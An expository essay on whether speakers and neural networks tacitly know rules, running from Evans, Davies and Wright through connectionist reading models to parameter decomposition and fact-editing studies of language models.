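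In Wright's retelling, a person who believes that something is poisonous can do much more with the belief. They might keep it away from their family, or make sure their family eats it. They might take a little more of it each day to build up resistance, or take just enough to make themselves too ill for an appointment they want to avoid. The same belief can serve many different projects, depending on the person's desires and other beliefs.

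The state for a is more like the rat's. Its only use is to help the speaker form beliefs about what sentences containing a mean. Those beliefs have many uses. Someone who knows that aF means that John is bald can say aF to inform a stranger, deny it to spare John's feelings, or keep quiet. But Wright could not think of any desire that leads the speaker to apply the axiom for a, or of anything else the speaker might do with it given different desires. He thought this was worse than the rat's position, because we can at least imagine a rat that carried the food to a rival's feeding place and slipped some into the experimenter's tea, and we might then begin to credit it with a belief.

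The philosopher John Campbell objected that knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House* also has few uses. Wright replied that the number of uses doesn't matter. What people do with this knowledge still varies with what they want and what else they believe.

### Isolated states and missing concepts

Grammar and vision also involve states that affect beliefs without being beliefs. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich 1978) calls such states *subdoxastic*. In experiments by the vision scientist Béla Julesz, people looked at two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one with each eye. When Julesz shifted part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. Something in the viewers' visual systems must have registered the shift, but the viewers could say only that some dots looked nearer than others.

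Stich thought subdoxastic states differ from beliefs in two ways. People cannot normally become conscious of what these states represent, and the states are *inferentially isolated*, meaning they combine with hardly any of a person's beliefs to produce new ones. Suppose your brain has stored a grammatical rule r and uses it to understand speech. You then come to believe that if r is true, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who also believed r would conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken, but you would not, because the stored rule does not combine with your new belief.

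Isolation matters even when people could easily become conscious of the fact. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a face, one of them retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men found the retouched face more attractive but could not say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. But Stich denies that they already believed the pupils were larger, because a man who believed that the earlobes were enlarged would probably not have concluded that several features were enlarged.

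Gilbert Harman counted states at a much lower level of processing as beliefs. He held that the brain uses the stimulation of the retina to infer how far away things are, and that since inference starts from beliefs, even this stimulation counts as something the perceiver believes. Stich thought that inference probably does occur at that level, but preferred to give up the principle that only beliefs can take part in it. This leaves room for the Evans–Davies account, because the states for a and F can then combine much as two premises do, even if neither is a belief.

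Many speakers also lack the concepts they would need to believe the rules. Barrios's *Knowledge of Grammar and Concept Possession* discusses a rule that explains why English speakers accept "John likes himself" but reject "John's mother likes himself". Roughly, "himself" needs a nearby antecedent (the word it refers back to), and every larger phrase that contains the antecedent must also contain "himself". The phrase "John's mother" contains "John" but not "himself", so "John" cannot be the antecedent. Linguists call this relation *c-command*.

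Barrios argues that nobody can believe a proposition without having the concepts in it, and that ordinary speakers do not have the concept of c-command. Young children speak competently long before they could understand it. People with Williams syndrome, who typically have IQ scores between 50 and 70, also judge accurately whether sentences conform to this rule. The linguist James Higginbotham accepted that speakers must then have the concept without being aware of it. But Barrios holds that someone who has a concept can apply it in more than one area of thought, whereas speakers with no training in linguistics use c-command only in processing language. Barrios concludes that the rule belongs to a subsystem of the speaker's mind and that the speaker does not believe it.

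Davies acknowledged all these differences between tacit and ordinary knowledge. He replied that the states have *nonconceptual content*, meaning that a theorist uses concepts to specify what they represent, but the subject does not need to have those concepts. For example, a scientist might describe a state of one of Julesz's viewers as representing that a dot on the left retina is displaced by five seconds of arc, although the viewer may never have heard of retinas or seconds of arc.

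Such content is worth attributing because it helps to explain what people do. When a speaker who revises one sentence containing F also revises the other nine, a state with content about F explains why exactly those sentences changed and why they changed in the same way. *Implicit cognition in relation to the conceptual/nonconceptual distinction* makes a stronger claim, that nonconceptual content explains both why people cannot state their implicit knowledge and why it counts as knowledge. The first part is plausible, because people cannot put something into words if they lack the concepts for it. But content is not enough for knowledge, since false beliefs and hallucinations have content too.

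Thornton concludes in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* that tacit knowledge of a theory of meaning "isn't any form of knowledge". He accepts that evidence about learning, loss and revision can narrow down which theory fits a speaker. This removes the objection that nothing would make one theory the speaker's own. But Evans had already conceded that speakers do not believe the axioms, and more evidence about which axioms fit does not change this. The speaker has no reasons for the axioms and may lack the concepts in them.

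If knowledge must be connected with reasons, Thornton is right. Davies could concede this and keep "tacit knowledge" as a technical term, much as physicists use "work" in a sense that doesn't imply tiring effort.

### A defence of real semantic knowledge

Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, argues that speakers have real knowledge of meaning, including some they can't put into words. She calls knowledge *implicit* if a person can't state it but can reason with it. Tacit knowledge in Evans's sense is different because it plays no part in the person's reasoning.

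Her argument starts from the idea that a fact can be someone's reason for acting only if they know it. Suppose Edmund's mother tells him that the ice on a pond is too thin for skating. She believes it is thick enough and is trying to trick him, but by chance it really is too thin. Edmund stays off the ice because he believes her, but he does not know that the ice is too thin, so its thinness is not his reason for staying off. If facts about meaning guide speakers as reasons, speakers must know those facts.

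Waights Hickman then describes cases in which they seem to do so. In one, David wants to arrange with Natalia to buy a surprise gift for Jane, who is sitting at the same table and speaks only English. He suggests they go to the market and look for a "regalo", Spanish for "gift". He chooses the word because of its meaning, because Natalia knows Spanish and Jane does not, and because speaking only Spanish would be rude and suspicious. This answers Wright's question about desire, because if David had wanted Jane to understand, the same knowledge would have led him to use a different word.

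David could tell someone what "regalo" means, so his knowledge is explicit, and the example does not show that speakers know rules they cannot state. "John saw the man with binoculars" comes closer to showing this. Speakers notice that either John or the man might have the binoculars, and they may pause to make one reading clear, but few could state the rules by which the grouping of words affects the meaning. Even so, speakers might need to know only that each grouping goes with a certain reading, and the rules that produce the readings could remain isolated. Waights Hickman allows that some semantic knowledge may be merely tacit and does not claim to have shown that speakers can reason with all of it.

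The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby holds that fluent speakers simply hear the meaning in people's words and do not rely on knowledge about the words. Waights Hickman compares fluent speakers with a chess player absorbed in strategy. The player doesn't think about how bishops move until someone makes an illegal move, but relies on that knowledge throughout the game.

In reply to Stich's example about Chomsky, Waights Hickman distinguishes knowing what a rule states from knowing that it is a rule of one's language. The belief that would refute Chomsky is really "if r is a rule of the language, Chomsky is mistaken", and a speaker who knows r implicitly may not know that r is a rule. Similarly, a patient with an unconscious belief might accept that their analyst is right if they hold that belief, without concluding that the analyst is right. The reply explains why implicit knowledge would be isolated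 from such inferences, but a merely tacit state would be isolated from them too.

This defence does not depend on the mirror constraint, and Waights Hickman makes no claim about causes in the brain. A speaker with the list theory might notice that all ten sentences containing *a* are about John, and use this to choose their words. They would then know what *a* refers to, but each sentence would still have a separate cause. Implicit knowledge of a rule is therefore not enough for tacit knowledge of it in the Evans–Davies sense.

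### Consciousness, norms and Chomsky's later view

John Searle objected to the idea that isolated states have content. On his view, a mental state can be about something only if it is suitably connected with consciousness, so a state that could never become conscious is part of the brain's machinery and does not represent anything. Smithies (2012) replies in *The Mental Lives of Zombies* that there are good empirical reasons to reject this connection. Julesz's experiments may provide one such reason. Vision scientists explain why the shifted dots seem nearer by attributing to the brain a representation of how far the two images differ, even though viewers are never conscious of that difference.

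Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker objected in 1984 to the idea of rules hidden in the mind. They held that a rule is a norm that people use to teach, correct and justify what they do, and that nobody can use a rule this way if it is inaccessible to everyone. One reply is that people can treat something as a norm without stating it. Waights Hickman takes up Wright's example of children who learn chess before they can speak. The children play well in positions they have never seen, object to illegal moves and accept legal ones. Evans and Davies have a simpler reply. They use rules to describe how a speaker's understanding is organised, and do not claim that the speaker consults the rules or feels bound by them.

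Chomsky later held that the language faculty is a part of the mind with a certain structure, not a body of knowledge that speakers hold true. In *Chomsky, Cognizing, and Tacit Knowledge*, Collins argues that linguists in Chomsky's tradition had always used "knowledge of language" only to pick out what they wanted to explain, not to claim that speakers know *that* the rules are true or know *how* to do something. This makes the dispute about the word "knowledge" less important for linguistics, but Quine's challenge remains. Anyone who claims that the language faculty has the structure of one grammar and not of an equivalent one still needs a criterion such as the mirror constraint.

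### The word and the criterion

Replacing "tacitly knows" with Wright's word "embodies" separates the objections to the word "knowledge" from the objections to the criterion. Evans's rat, Stich's isolated states and the missing concepts are no reason to deny that a speaker embodies the 20-axiom theory. Thornton's conclusion that this is not knowledge, Baker and Hacker's view of rules, and Chomsky's later position are no reason to deny it either. A speaker with one state for each word would still differ from a speaker with a list.

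Changing the word does not answer Wright's supplemented list, which threatens the criterion itself. If the criterion required only shared causes, it would not concern meaning, and it would wrongly include the speaker with the nutrient grid. Thornton's doubt about what makes a process informational also threatens the criterion, because Davies relies on information to exclude that speaker. Searle's objection affects both the word and the criterion. If isolated states have no content, they are not knowledge, and Davies cannot say that they contain information either. Even then, replacing one state with a duplicate of another would distinguish a speaker with one state for each word from the speaker with the grid.

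## Davies's argument that distributed networks know rules only approximately

A neural network could meet the Evans–Davies criterion if one set of weights helped cause all the transitions that a rule covers. In papers from 1989 to 1991, Davies argued that networks with distributed representations do not meet it. Davies held that even when such a network behaves as a rule requires, the claim that it tacitly knows the rule is "at best, approximately correct".

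His reasoning has five steps:

1. A system tacitly knows a rule only if all the transitions that the rule covers share a causal common factor.
2. One mechanism can contribute to all those transitions only if their inputs share a physical property that the mechanism responds to. Davies calls this a *syntactic property*.
3. In a network with distributed representations, the pattern of activation for a concept varies with its context, so inputs that involve the same concept need not share any such property.
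4. Different patterns bring different weights into play, so no single pattern of weights is common to all the transitions.
5. Strictly speaking, then, the network does not tacitly know the rule.

The first step is the mirror constraint with no allowance for near misses. A mechanism that handled 24 of the 25 strings beginning with B would not be enough. (The philosopher Céline Budding has since proposed a weaker condition.)

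The second step is easiest to see with Syst, the reader with one mechanism for each letter in each position. Suppose a printer gave initial B a different shape in each of its 25 strings, and the shapes had nothing in common. Syst's mechanism for initial B would have no shared property to respond to. An engineer could add a device that listed the 25 shapes and turned each into the same signal, but then the systematic part of the process would begin only after that device. A printed letter's shape is a "syntactic" property, in a sense unrelated to grammar, if a machine can use it to treat every B alike.

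### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

The third step relies on the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who asked in the late 1980s what pattern of activation might represent coffee. He imagined a network whose units stand for small features, such as "upright container", "hot liquid" and "burnt odour". We can find a pattern for coffee by taking the pattern for a cup of coffee and subtracting the pattern for an empty cup. This leaves features such as hot brown liquid, a burnt odour and liquid touching porcelain. But subtracting the can from a can of coffee leaves brown granules, and starting with a coffee tree gives us beans. Smolensky thought that these patterns have a family resemblance. They overlap in various ways but need not share a common core.

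A much simplified version has four feature units:

| Unit | Coffee in a cup | Coffee in a can | Coffee on a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown granules | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Beans | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the network conforms to the rule that coffee contains caffeine by turning on an output unit for caffeine in all three contexts. For the cup, the weights from "hot liquid" and "burnt odour" turn it on together. For the tree, the weight from "beans" is enough by itself, and deleting it would make the network's output wrong for the tree but not for the cup or the can. The cup and the can share the weight from "burnt odour", but this weight must not be enough by itself, or burnt toast would also turn on the caffeine unit. No weight contributes in all three contexts, so the network has no causal common factor for the rule. But it also doesn't have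 three entirely separate mechanisms, as a list would.

Smolensky accepted something close to Davies's conclusion. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* calls his account "Newtonian", after Newton's laws, which describe the motion of everyday objects very well although the underlying physics is different. On this account, a grammar describes an idealised part of what a network does, but tacit knowledge of the grammar does not explain why the network does it. The paper contrasts this with "rogue" models, in which one of two systems, or one of two aspects of a single system, embodies the grammar. Davies's argument gives no reason to think that a rogue model would fail his criterion.

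The fourth step, from varying patterns to varying weights, is weaker than it looks. Take a network with just two feature units, whose activations are (4, 1) for coffee in a cup, (3, 2) for coffee in a can and (2, 3) for coffee on a tree. Neither unit has the same activation in any two contexts. But suppose the caffeine unit adds the two activations, each with a weight of 1, and comes on when the total is above 4. Coffee then gives a total of 5 every time, and both weights contribute every time. If the patterns for tea are (1, 1) and (2, 1), their totals are 2 and 3, and the caffeine unit stays off. (The designer of this network has evidently never read the side of a tea packet.)

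The patterns in this second network vary just as Smolensky described, but the same pair of weights operates in all three transitions. Davies's argument depends on whether the variation makes a difference to the next weights. It succeeds for the network in the table and fails for this one, and we cannot tell which of the two a trained network resembles from the context-dependence of its patterns alone.

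### Fodor's conditions on syntax

Davies took his notion of a syntactic property from Jerry Fodor, for whom such a property has to meet three conditions:

- It is a physical property of the representation, though possibly an abstract one, like the shape of a letter as opposed to the ink in a particular copy.
- It corresponds systematically to what the representation means.
- It helps to determine what the representation causes.

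The printed word "coffee" meets all three conditions. Its shape is physical, the same shape occurs wherever the word occurs, and a card-sorting machine could respond to it.

The activation patterns in Smolensky's example meet the first and third conditions. Each pattern is a physical state of the units, and together with the weights it determines what happens next. The patterns fail the second condition because no one pattern occurs whenever the network represents coffee. Defining a property that they all share, that of being on the list of patterns for coffee, does not solve the problem. That property corresponds to the meaning, but it fails the third condition because the units downstream respond to the particular pattern and not to its being on the list. A total of 5 in the two-unit network meets all three conditions, since it is a physical quantity, occurs with coffee in every context,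 and turns on the caffeine unit.

This mattered a good deal at the time. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that connectionists (researchers who model the mind with neural networks) and their classical opponents both believe in mental representations, but that only the classical theorists are committed to a *language of thought*. In a language of thought, representations have parts that combine much as words do, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts.

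In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991), Davies argued from common sense for a language of thought. We ordinarily suppose that people have concepts and use them in inferences. He claimed that someone who has a concept must draw the inferences that belong to it in a causally systematic way. By the second step above, the thoughts in those inferences must then share a syntactic property, which Davies took to amount to a language of thought. If the brain turned out to be a network of Smolensky's kind, its states would have no such properties, so people would not be thinkers in the ordinary sense. Davies called this conflict *prima facie*, meaning that further work might remove it, but he also discussed the "eliminativist" possibility that common sense is wrong to suppose that there are thinkers.

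### Networks that read aloud

Meanwhile, psychologists were arguing about real networks that performed the same task as Syst and List. According to the *dual-route* theory of reading, people can pronounce a printed word either by retrieving its whole pronunciation from memory or by assembling one from rules that link spellings to sounds. The first route explains how people read irregular words such as "pint", and the second explains how they read strings they have never seen, such as "zat".

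In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland presented a three-layer network that had no dictionary or pronunciation rules. It learned from printed words paired with their sounds, and they proposed that its single procedure could replace both routes. They thought English spelling was too irregular for rules to capture well, and that rules were at best an imperfect generalisation about what a reader learns.

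Reading non-words is the obvious test of this, since a dictionary doesn't contain them. Seidenberg and McClelland reported that the network's error scores distinguished non-words that people read quickly and accurately from those they find harder. In 1990, Derek Besner and colleagues applied a stricter standard by checking whether the network activated the right output units, and found that it read non-words very poorly. Critics concluded that Seidenberg and McClelland had built only the dictionary half of the dual-route theory, and that a second route was necessary after all.

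The psychologist Sally Andrews, in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*, attributes much of the trouble to how the network's designers coded letters. They used a version of a scheme that represents each letter together with its neighbours, so the B in BAM is coded roughly as "start, B, A" and the B in BEN as "start, B, E". Each input unit responded to many such triples, so the codes for similar words overlapped, but nothing ensured that the same letter activated the same units in different words. The network was therefore much like Syst with the perverse printer.

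Seidenberg and McClelland had themselves blamed the coding and the limited set of training words. Andrews doubts that the training words were to blame, because other models learned from essentially the same words and read non-words well. One was a computer version of the dual-route theory. Another was an improved network that David Plaut and McClelland described in 1993. It had a separate input unit for each grapheme (a letter or group of letters that spells one sound) in each position, and a separate output unit for each sound. It also had connections that let activity settle into stable patterns called *attractors*.

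The improved network kept its distributed hidden layer and generalised well, but this does not clearly refute Davies. The attractors and the new coding were introduced together, so the result does not show which was responsible. Plaut and McClelland credited the attractors. Andrews finds it equally plausible that the new coding was entirely responsible, because it presented words already divided into the units that spelling rules mention. In that case, the syntactic property in the second step of Davies's argument came from the designers and did not have to develop in the network.

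A shared input property is in any case not enough for a shared mechanism. We can build List as a network with fifteen input units, one for each letter in each position, and 125 hidden units, one for each string. The hidden unit for BAM computes

h = f(b + a + m − 2)

where b, a and m are 1 if the string has initial B, middle A and final M, and f turns negative numbers into zero. BAM gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. Any other string matches in at most two letters, so it gives 0. Each hidden unit then turns on the three sounds for its own string. All 25 strings beginning with B activate the same input unit, so they share a property that is physical, corresponds to the letter and affects what happens next. But the network still handles each string separately. If we remove the hidden unit for BAM, it can still read the other 124.

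A network that needs a hidden unit for each string cannot read a string for which it has none. Plaut and McClelland's network read new strings, so it was not a list of that kind. But a network might read a new string by drawing on whichever familiar words resemble it, with a different mixture of weights for each string. Seidenberg and McClelland described their own model this way, saying that its output depended on "the properties of all the words presented during training". A network might also have a common factor for some letters, or for pairs of letters. According to Andrews, what the improved network learned seemed to divide into components, particularly for regular words.

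Andrews, citing Davies's 1990 paper on networks, allows that a system that reads non-words correctly knows rules at one level, however it manages this. In a more demanding sense, a system knows rules only if the components of the input have their own causal role in producing the output. Good performance on non-words establishes the first kind of knowledge, which is conformity to a rule extended to new cases. The Evans–Davies criterion requires the second, and establishing that requires finding out how the weights are organised.

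### Schröder's objections

In 1998 the philosopher Jürgen Schröder objected that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to establish a language of thought. The two-unit network helps to show why this is plausible. A total activation of 5 is a syntactic property by Davies's definition, and it lets one mechanism treat coffee the same way in every context. But the total is not a symbol, because it has no parts that could recombine with other symbols, as "John" and "is bald" can in other sentences. Causal systematicity therefore requires the inputs to have something in common, but this may be far less than a language. Schröder also objected that Davies begged the question when he argued that thought must be causally systematic.

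If this is right, networks conflict less with common sense than Davies feared, because a network could be systematic without having a language of thought. This point does not affect the claim that networks with distributed representations lack even systematicity.

Schröder's other objection is that if only strict causal systematicity counts, the criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables such as List, since both fail it. This seems wrong, because a distributed network can often generalise to new cases, and deleting one of its weights usually changes many outputs slightly, whereas deleting an entry from a table affects only one. Davies could fairly reply that "approximately correct" already puts such a network closer to Syst than to List, but his criterion has no scale for measuring how close.

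Schröder therefore proposed a modified version of causal systematicity, which he connected with the idea that one *categorical base* can underlie several dispositions. A categorical base is the physical make-up that gives a thing its dispositions. Copper, for example, conducts both heat and electricity largely because of its free electrons. Likewise, one set of weights might give a network one disposition to pronounce initial B correctly and another to pronounce final M correctly, without any part of the weights serving only one of them. A look-up table has a separate base for each string, so the modified criterion can distinguish it from the network.

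This led Schröder to distinguish a rule's *psychological reality* from its *causal efficacy*. A rule might be psychologically real, in that the network has a disposition corresponding to it, even though no cause inside the network corresponds to that rule alone. Quine objected that rules which merely fit behaviour do not guide it. Schröder's distinction allows for rules that are more than convenient descriptions, even though they are not separate causes.

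It is hard to say which rules are real in this sense. If the base can be the network's entire set of weights, the same base underlies every regularity in its behaviour, including those that extensionally equivalent rules describe. The three leap-year rules would be equally real in a network that gave the right answers. List's whole table could also count as a single base unless something excludes it, much as being awake had to be excluded from the causes of a speaker's understanding. Davies's stricter condition avoids both problems by requiring a cause for each rule. Whether any distributed network meets that condition is an empirical question, and in 1998 nobody had a good way to answer it.

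### Splitting a network into components

Interventions on activations can show whether a network uses a particular pattern, but Davies's fourth step is about weights. Since 2025 a small group of researchers has been developing *parameter decomposition*, a way to study the weights themselves. (Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training, and most of them are weights.) *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a network's mechanisms need not coincide with its units or layers. One mechanism might be spread over many units in several layers, and each of those units might also serve other mechanisms.

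Their example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. Even if the relevant weights are spread throughout the network, one direction in the space of all its weights may implement this fact. Changing the weights along that direction should change the output when the network uses the fact, and removing that part of the weights should make no difference when it doesn't.

Braun and colleagues write all the weights of a trained network as one long list of numbers, θ, and look for components of the same length that add up to it:

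θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Two components can share a weight. For example, a weight of 0.9 might be the sum of 0.5 from one component and 0.4 from another. There are endless ways to split θ like this, so the method uses training to find a split in which the components add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed for any one input, and each is as simple as possible. For each input, the method estimates how much every component contributes to the output, runs the network on only the few with the highest estimates, and adjusts the components to bring the result closer to the original output.

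The requirement that components add up to the actual weights matters for Quine's problem. As Braun and colleagues point out, different weights can produce the same behaviour, so components that only reproduced a network's outputs might describe a different, extensionally equivalent network.

They tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The simplest compresses five input features into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Its weights form a grid with two rows and five columns, one column per feature, and when only one feature is present, only its column matters. The five columns are therefore the natural mechanisms, even though they all share the same two hidden units. The method recovered all five in almost exactly the right directions, with an average similarity of 0.998 out of 1, though they were about a tenth too small. Standard techniques for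 factoring a matrix could have found at most two components, because the grid has only two rows.

The second network bears more directly on Davies. It learned to compute 100 functions, one for each of 100 inputs, with only 50 hidden units, so each unit had to help compute several functions. Braun and colleagues nevertheless recovered a component for each function. When they removed half of the components but kept the one for the current input, the output barely changed. When they removed that one too, the error rose sharply. The separation was imperfect, since some components also helped compute a second function. The third network spread the same task over two layers of 25 hidden units each. The method again found a component for each function, but more of these components also helped compute a second one.

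A network can therefore have separate causes for separate functions even when no unit belongs to just one function. This removes one reason for believing Davies's fourth step, namely that distributed processing must mix the causes inseparably. The third step remains untested in these networks, because each of the 100 inputs always enters along one fixed direction. Like Plaut and McClelland with their graphemes, the designers built in a shared property for the mechanism to respond to. A harder test would have used inputs whose representation changes with context, such as coffee in a cup and coffee in a can.

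### Common factors in a language model

Giving every component as many numbers as the whole network is too expensive for anything large. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes how the next version, *stochastic parameter decomposition*, made the method more practical. It splits each grid of weights, W, into simpler *subcomponents*, each of which consists of two lists of numbers, V and U. If x is the vector of incoming activations, then

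Wx = (V₁·x)U₁ + (V₂·x)U₂ + …

where V·x means multiplying each activation by the matching number in V and adding up the results. Each subcomponent computes one such total and writes a multiple of U to the next stage. In the two-unit coffee network, V is (1, 1) and V·x is 5 in all three contexts. A subcomponent is thus just the kind of mechanism that could respond in the same way to patterns that differ from one context to the next.

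The stochastic version also trains a second network to estimate which subcomponents are necessary for a given input. The rest should be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, so the method repeatedly removes random amounts of them and checks whether the output changes. This test is stricter than removing them all at once. If one subcomponent adds 2 to an output and another subtracts 2, removing both changes nothing, but removing either alone changes the output, so both count as necessary.

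In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made the test harder still by also searching for the combination of removals that does the most damage. They applied this method, *adversarial parameter decomposition*, to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. Earlier work had decomposed only toy transformers and a single layer of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205, or roughly 2%, were necessary at any one position in a text.

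Given enough subcomponents, such a method could turn a Syst into a List by assigning one subcomponent to each input and reporting that only one was necessary each time. The requirement about removing combinations guards against this. If the method has replaced one shared mechanism with many narrow ones that overlap, each may give the right output for its own input when the others are off. But when some of the others are partly on, their contributions add up to an output that is too large and points in the wrong direction. Bushnaq and colleagues checked for this problem by varying the number of available subcomponents from half the original number to four times as many. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above). Transcoders, which approximate a network's layers with new units of their own, used nearly all the extra capacity they were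 given.

Some of the subcomponents look like causal common factors. One in the second layer responds to the word "it", with or without a capital letter or a leading space. These variants are different tokens with different embeddings, and the first layer has already processed their vectors, so one piece of the weights handles several input patterns for the same word. Two other subcomponents make the model attend to the previous few tokens. Together they span several *attention heads*, the parts into which designers divide an attention layer, and removing just one of the two greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

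Closing brackets is closer to a rule with many cases. After the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing either of two subcomponents in the MLPs lowered this to 0.158 or 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing marks, such as a round bracket. The two subcomponents evidently help determine which bracket comes next, while something else determines that a bracket is due. Other subcomponents respond to unclosed brackets of several kinds. The model therefore seems to fall between having one rule for all brackets and having a separate habit for each, like the readers that treat some letters singly and others in pairs.

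The number of subcomponents needed for such a prediction depends heavily on the test. When Bushnaq and colleagues switched everything else off, 14 were enough to predict ">" after "v". But those 14 failed completely when an adversarial search could switch parts of the others back on. The same prediction one step earlier, after "u", needed 162 subcomponents under the adversarial test. A researcher who used the more lenient test might report a neat common factor and miss most of the causes.

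The decomposition is also far from complete. When the model runs on only the subcomponents that the method marks as necessary, it predicts text about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. Longer adversarial searches break it altogether. Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete robustness may not be desirable, but the incompleteness still matters for Davies's claim that rules describe a network only approximately. The missing part may include the context-dependent detail that he thought would spoil the rules. Some subcomponents also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when V·x was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative, so a shared subcomponent is not always a shared mechanism.

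Davies's requirement about revision has a counterpart here. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced its U with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. This one change raised the probability of "o" after many different openings, much as changing one state for F changes what ten sentences mean to a speaker. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects.

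The result shows that the subcomponent responds to emoticons as a class. It is weaker evidence that this subcomponent was the common cause of the model's original completions, because at least five others in the same layer also respond to the start of emoticons, and the edit made this one's output so strong that it could override theirs. A test closer to Davies's requirement would change the direction of the subcomponent's output while keeping its normal strength, and check whether all the completions changed together.

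To test Davies's fourth step, a researcher would choose a rule, collect inputs it covers in as many contexts as possible, and find which subcomponents are necessary for each input. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) makes this more practical with a version of the method that recovers only the mechanisms for a chosen set of data. If the same subcomponents were necessary in every context, and removing them disrupted the rule everywhere while leaving other behaviour alone, the fourth step would be false for that rule. If each context needed a different but overlapping set of subcomponents, Davies would be right, and the amount of overlap would measure how approximate the network's knowledge was.

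## Budding's argument that language models can have tacit knowledge

The philosopher Céline Budding accepts most of Davies's account of tacit knowledge but not his conclusion about neural networks. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that large language models can tacitly know facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. She also argues that there is preliminary evidence that some do. She sets aside whether this is knowledge in any stronger sense.

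Budding reports that Nardi Lam had already argued, in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge* (2022), that people explaining AI systems should aim to identify and describe the systems' tacit knowledge, but that Lam did not show that neural networks have any. Suppose a bank explains that its network refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low. If this explanation is a claim of tacit knowledge, it is about causes inside the network, so it can be false even if the network refuses everyone with a low income.

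### Paris, Berlin and three conditions

Budding's example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Its prompts include "The Eiffel Tower is located in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and "The Brandenburg Gate is located in". If it always gives the right city, it conforms to the facts about where these landmarks are. Budding takes from Davies three conditions for saying that it also tacitly knows them:

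- *Semantic description*: the network's inputs and outputs must stand for something. Language models meet this condition easily, since their inputs and outputs are words.
- *Causal systematicity*: a single process must lead to "Paris" from every prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is, and another to "Berlin" from every prompt about where the Brandenburg Gate is. A network that had memorised each prompt with its answer would fail, as List does.
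- *Syntactic structure*: prompts about the same fact must share a property that makes the network process them in the same way.

The common cause must correspond to a fact, not just to an answer. Prompts about the Sacré-Cœur also lead to "Paris", but they concern a different fact, so they can have a different cause.

Davies denied that distributed networks have syntactic structure. Budding replies that Davies's condition is too strict for language models because it requires prompts with similar meanings to share an identical property. Budding argues that the embedding layer only needs to place these prompts close together in vector space, since their closeness leads the model to handle them with the same process.

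### Closeness and repeated words

Closeness is not quite the right substitute. In the two-unit coffee network, the pattern for coffee in a can, (3, 2), is √2 away from both the pattern for coffee in a cup, (4, 1), and one of the patterns for tea, (2, 1). The network still separates coffee from tea perfectly, because it responds only to the sum of the two values.

Real embeddings raise the same problem. "Paris" and "Berlin" probably lie close together, since both are European capitals and occur in similar sentences, but a model that treated them alike would get most questions about them wrong. Closeness may make the next weights more likely to respond to something the relevant inputs share, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

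For repeated words, Davies's condition may not need weakening. A transformer's embedding layer looks up the same vector for a token wherever it occurs. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. So "coffee" contributes the same vector to "a cup of coffee" and "a can of coffee", and the next weights can respond to this shared property, much as Syst responds to the shape of the letter B. Budding describes embeddings as also containing information about context, but the surrounding text affects a token's vector only in later layers.

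In models like GPT-2, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so the prompts "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle is located in the city of" give the same vectors for "The Space Needle" in every layer. These vectors vary only when different text comes before the name. The strict condition is hardest to meet when different words refer to the same thing, as "Prince" and "the singer of *Purple Rain*" do, and Budding needs a weaker condition for these cases.

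### Tracing and editing a fact

Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from 2022, when Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a language model stores a fact. Their method, *causal tracing*, involves running the model three times:

1. They give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all its activations as it predicts "Seattle".
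2. They run the prompt again after adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one activation from the first run, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

They did this for 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLPs' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

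They then tested this idea by changing facts, using a method called *rank-one model editing*, or ROME. It treats one grid of weights in an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a *key* k, which identifies the subject, into a *value* Wk, which carries facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they find its usual key, k\*, by averaging over 50 short random texts that end with its name. Next they search for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally they adjust W so that k\* produces v\*. After the edit, the value for any key k is

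Wk + g(k)(v\* − Wk\*)

where g(k) measures how far k resembles k\*, on a scale that gives k\* itself a 1. For the Space Needle, g is close to 1 and the new value replaces the old one. For a subject with a very different key, g is close to 0 and little changes.

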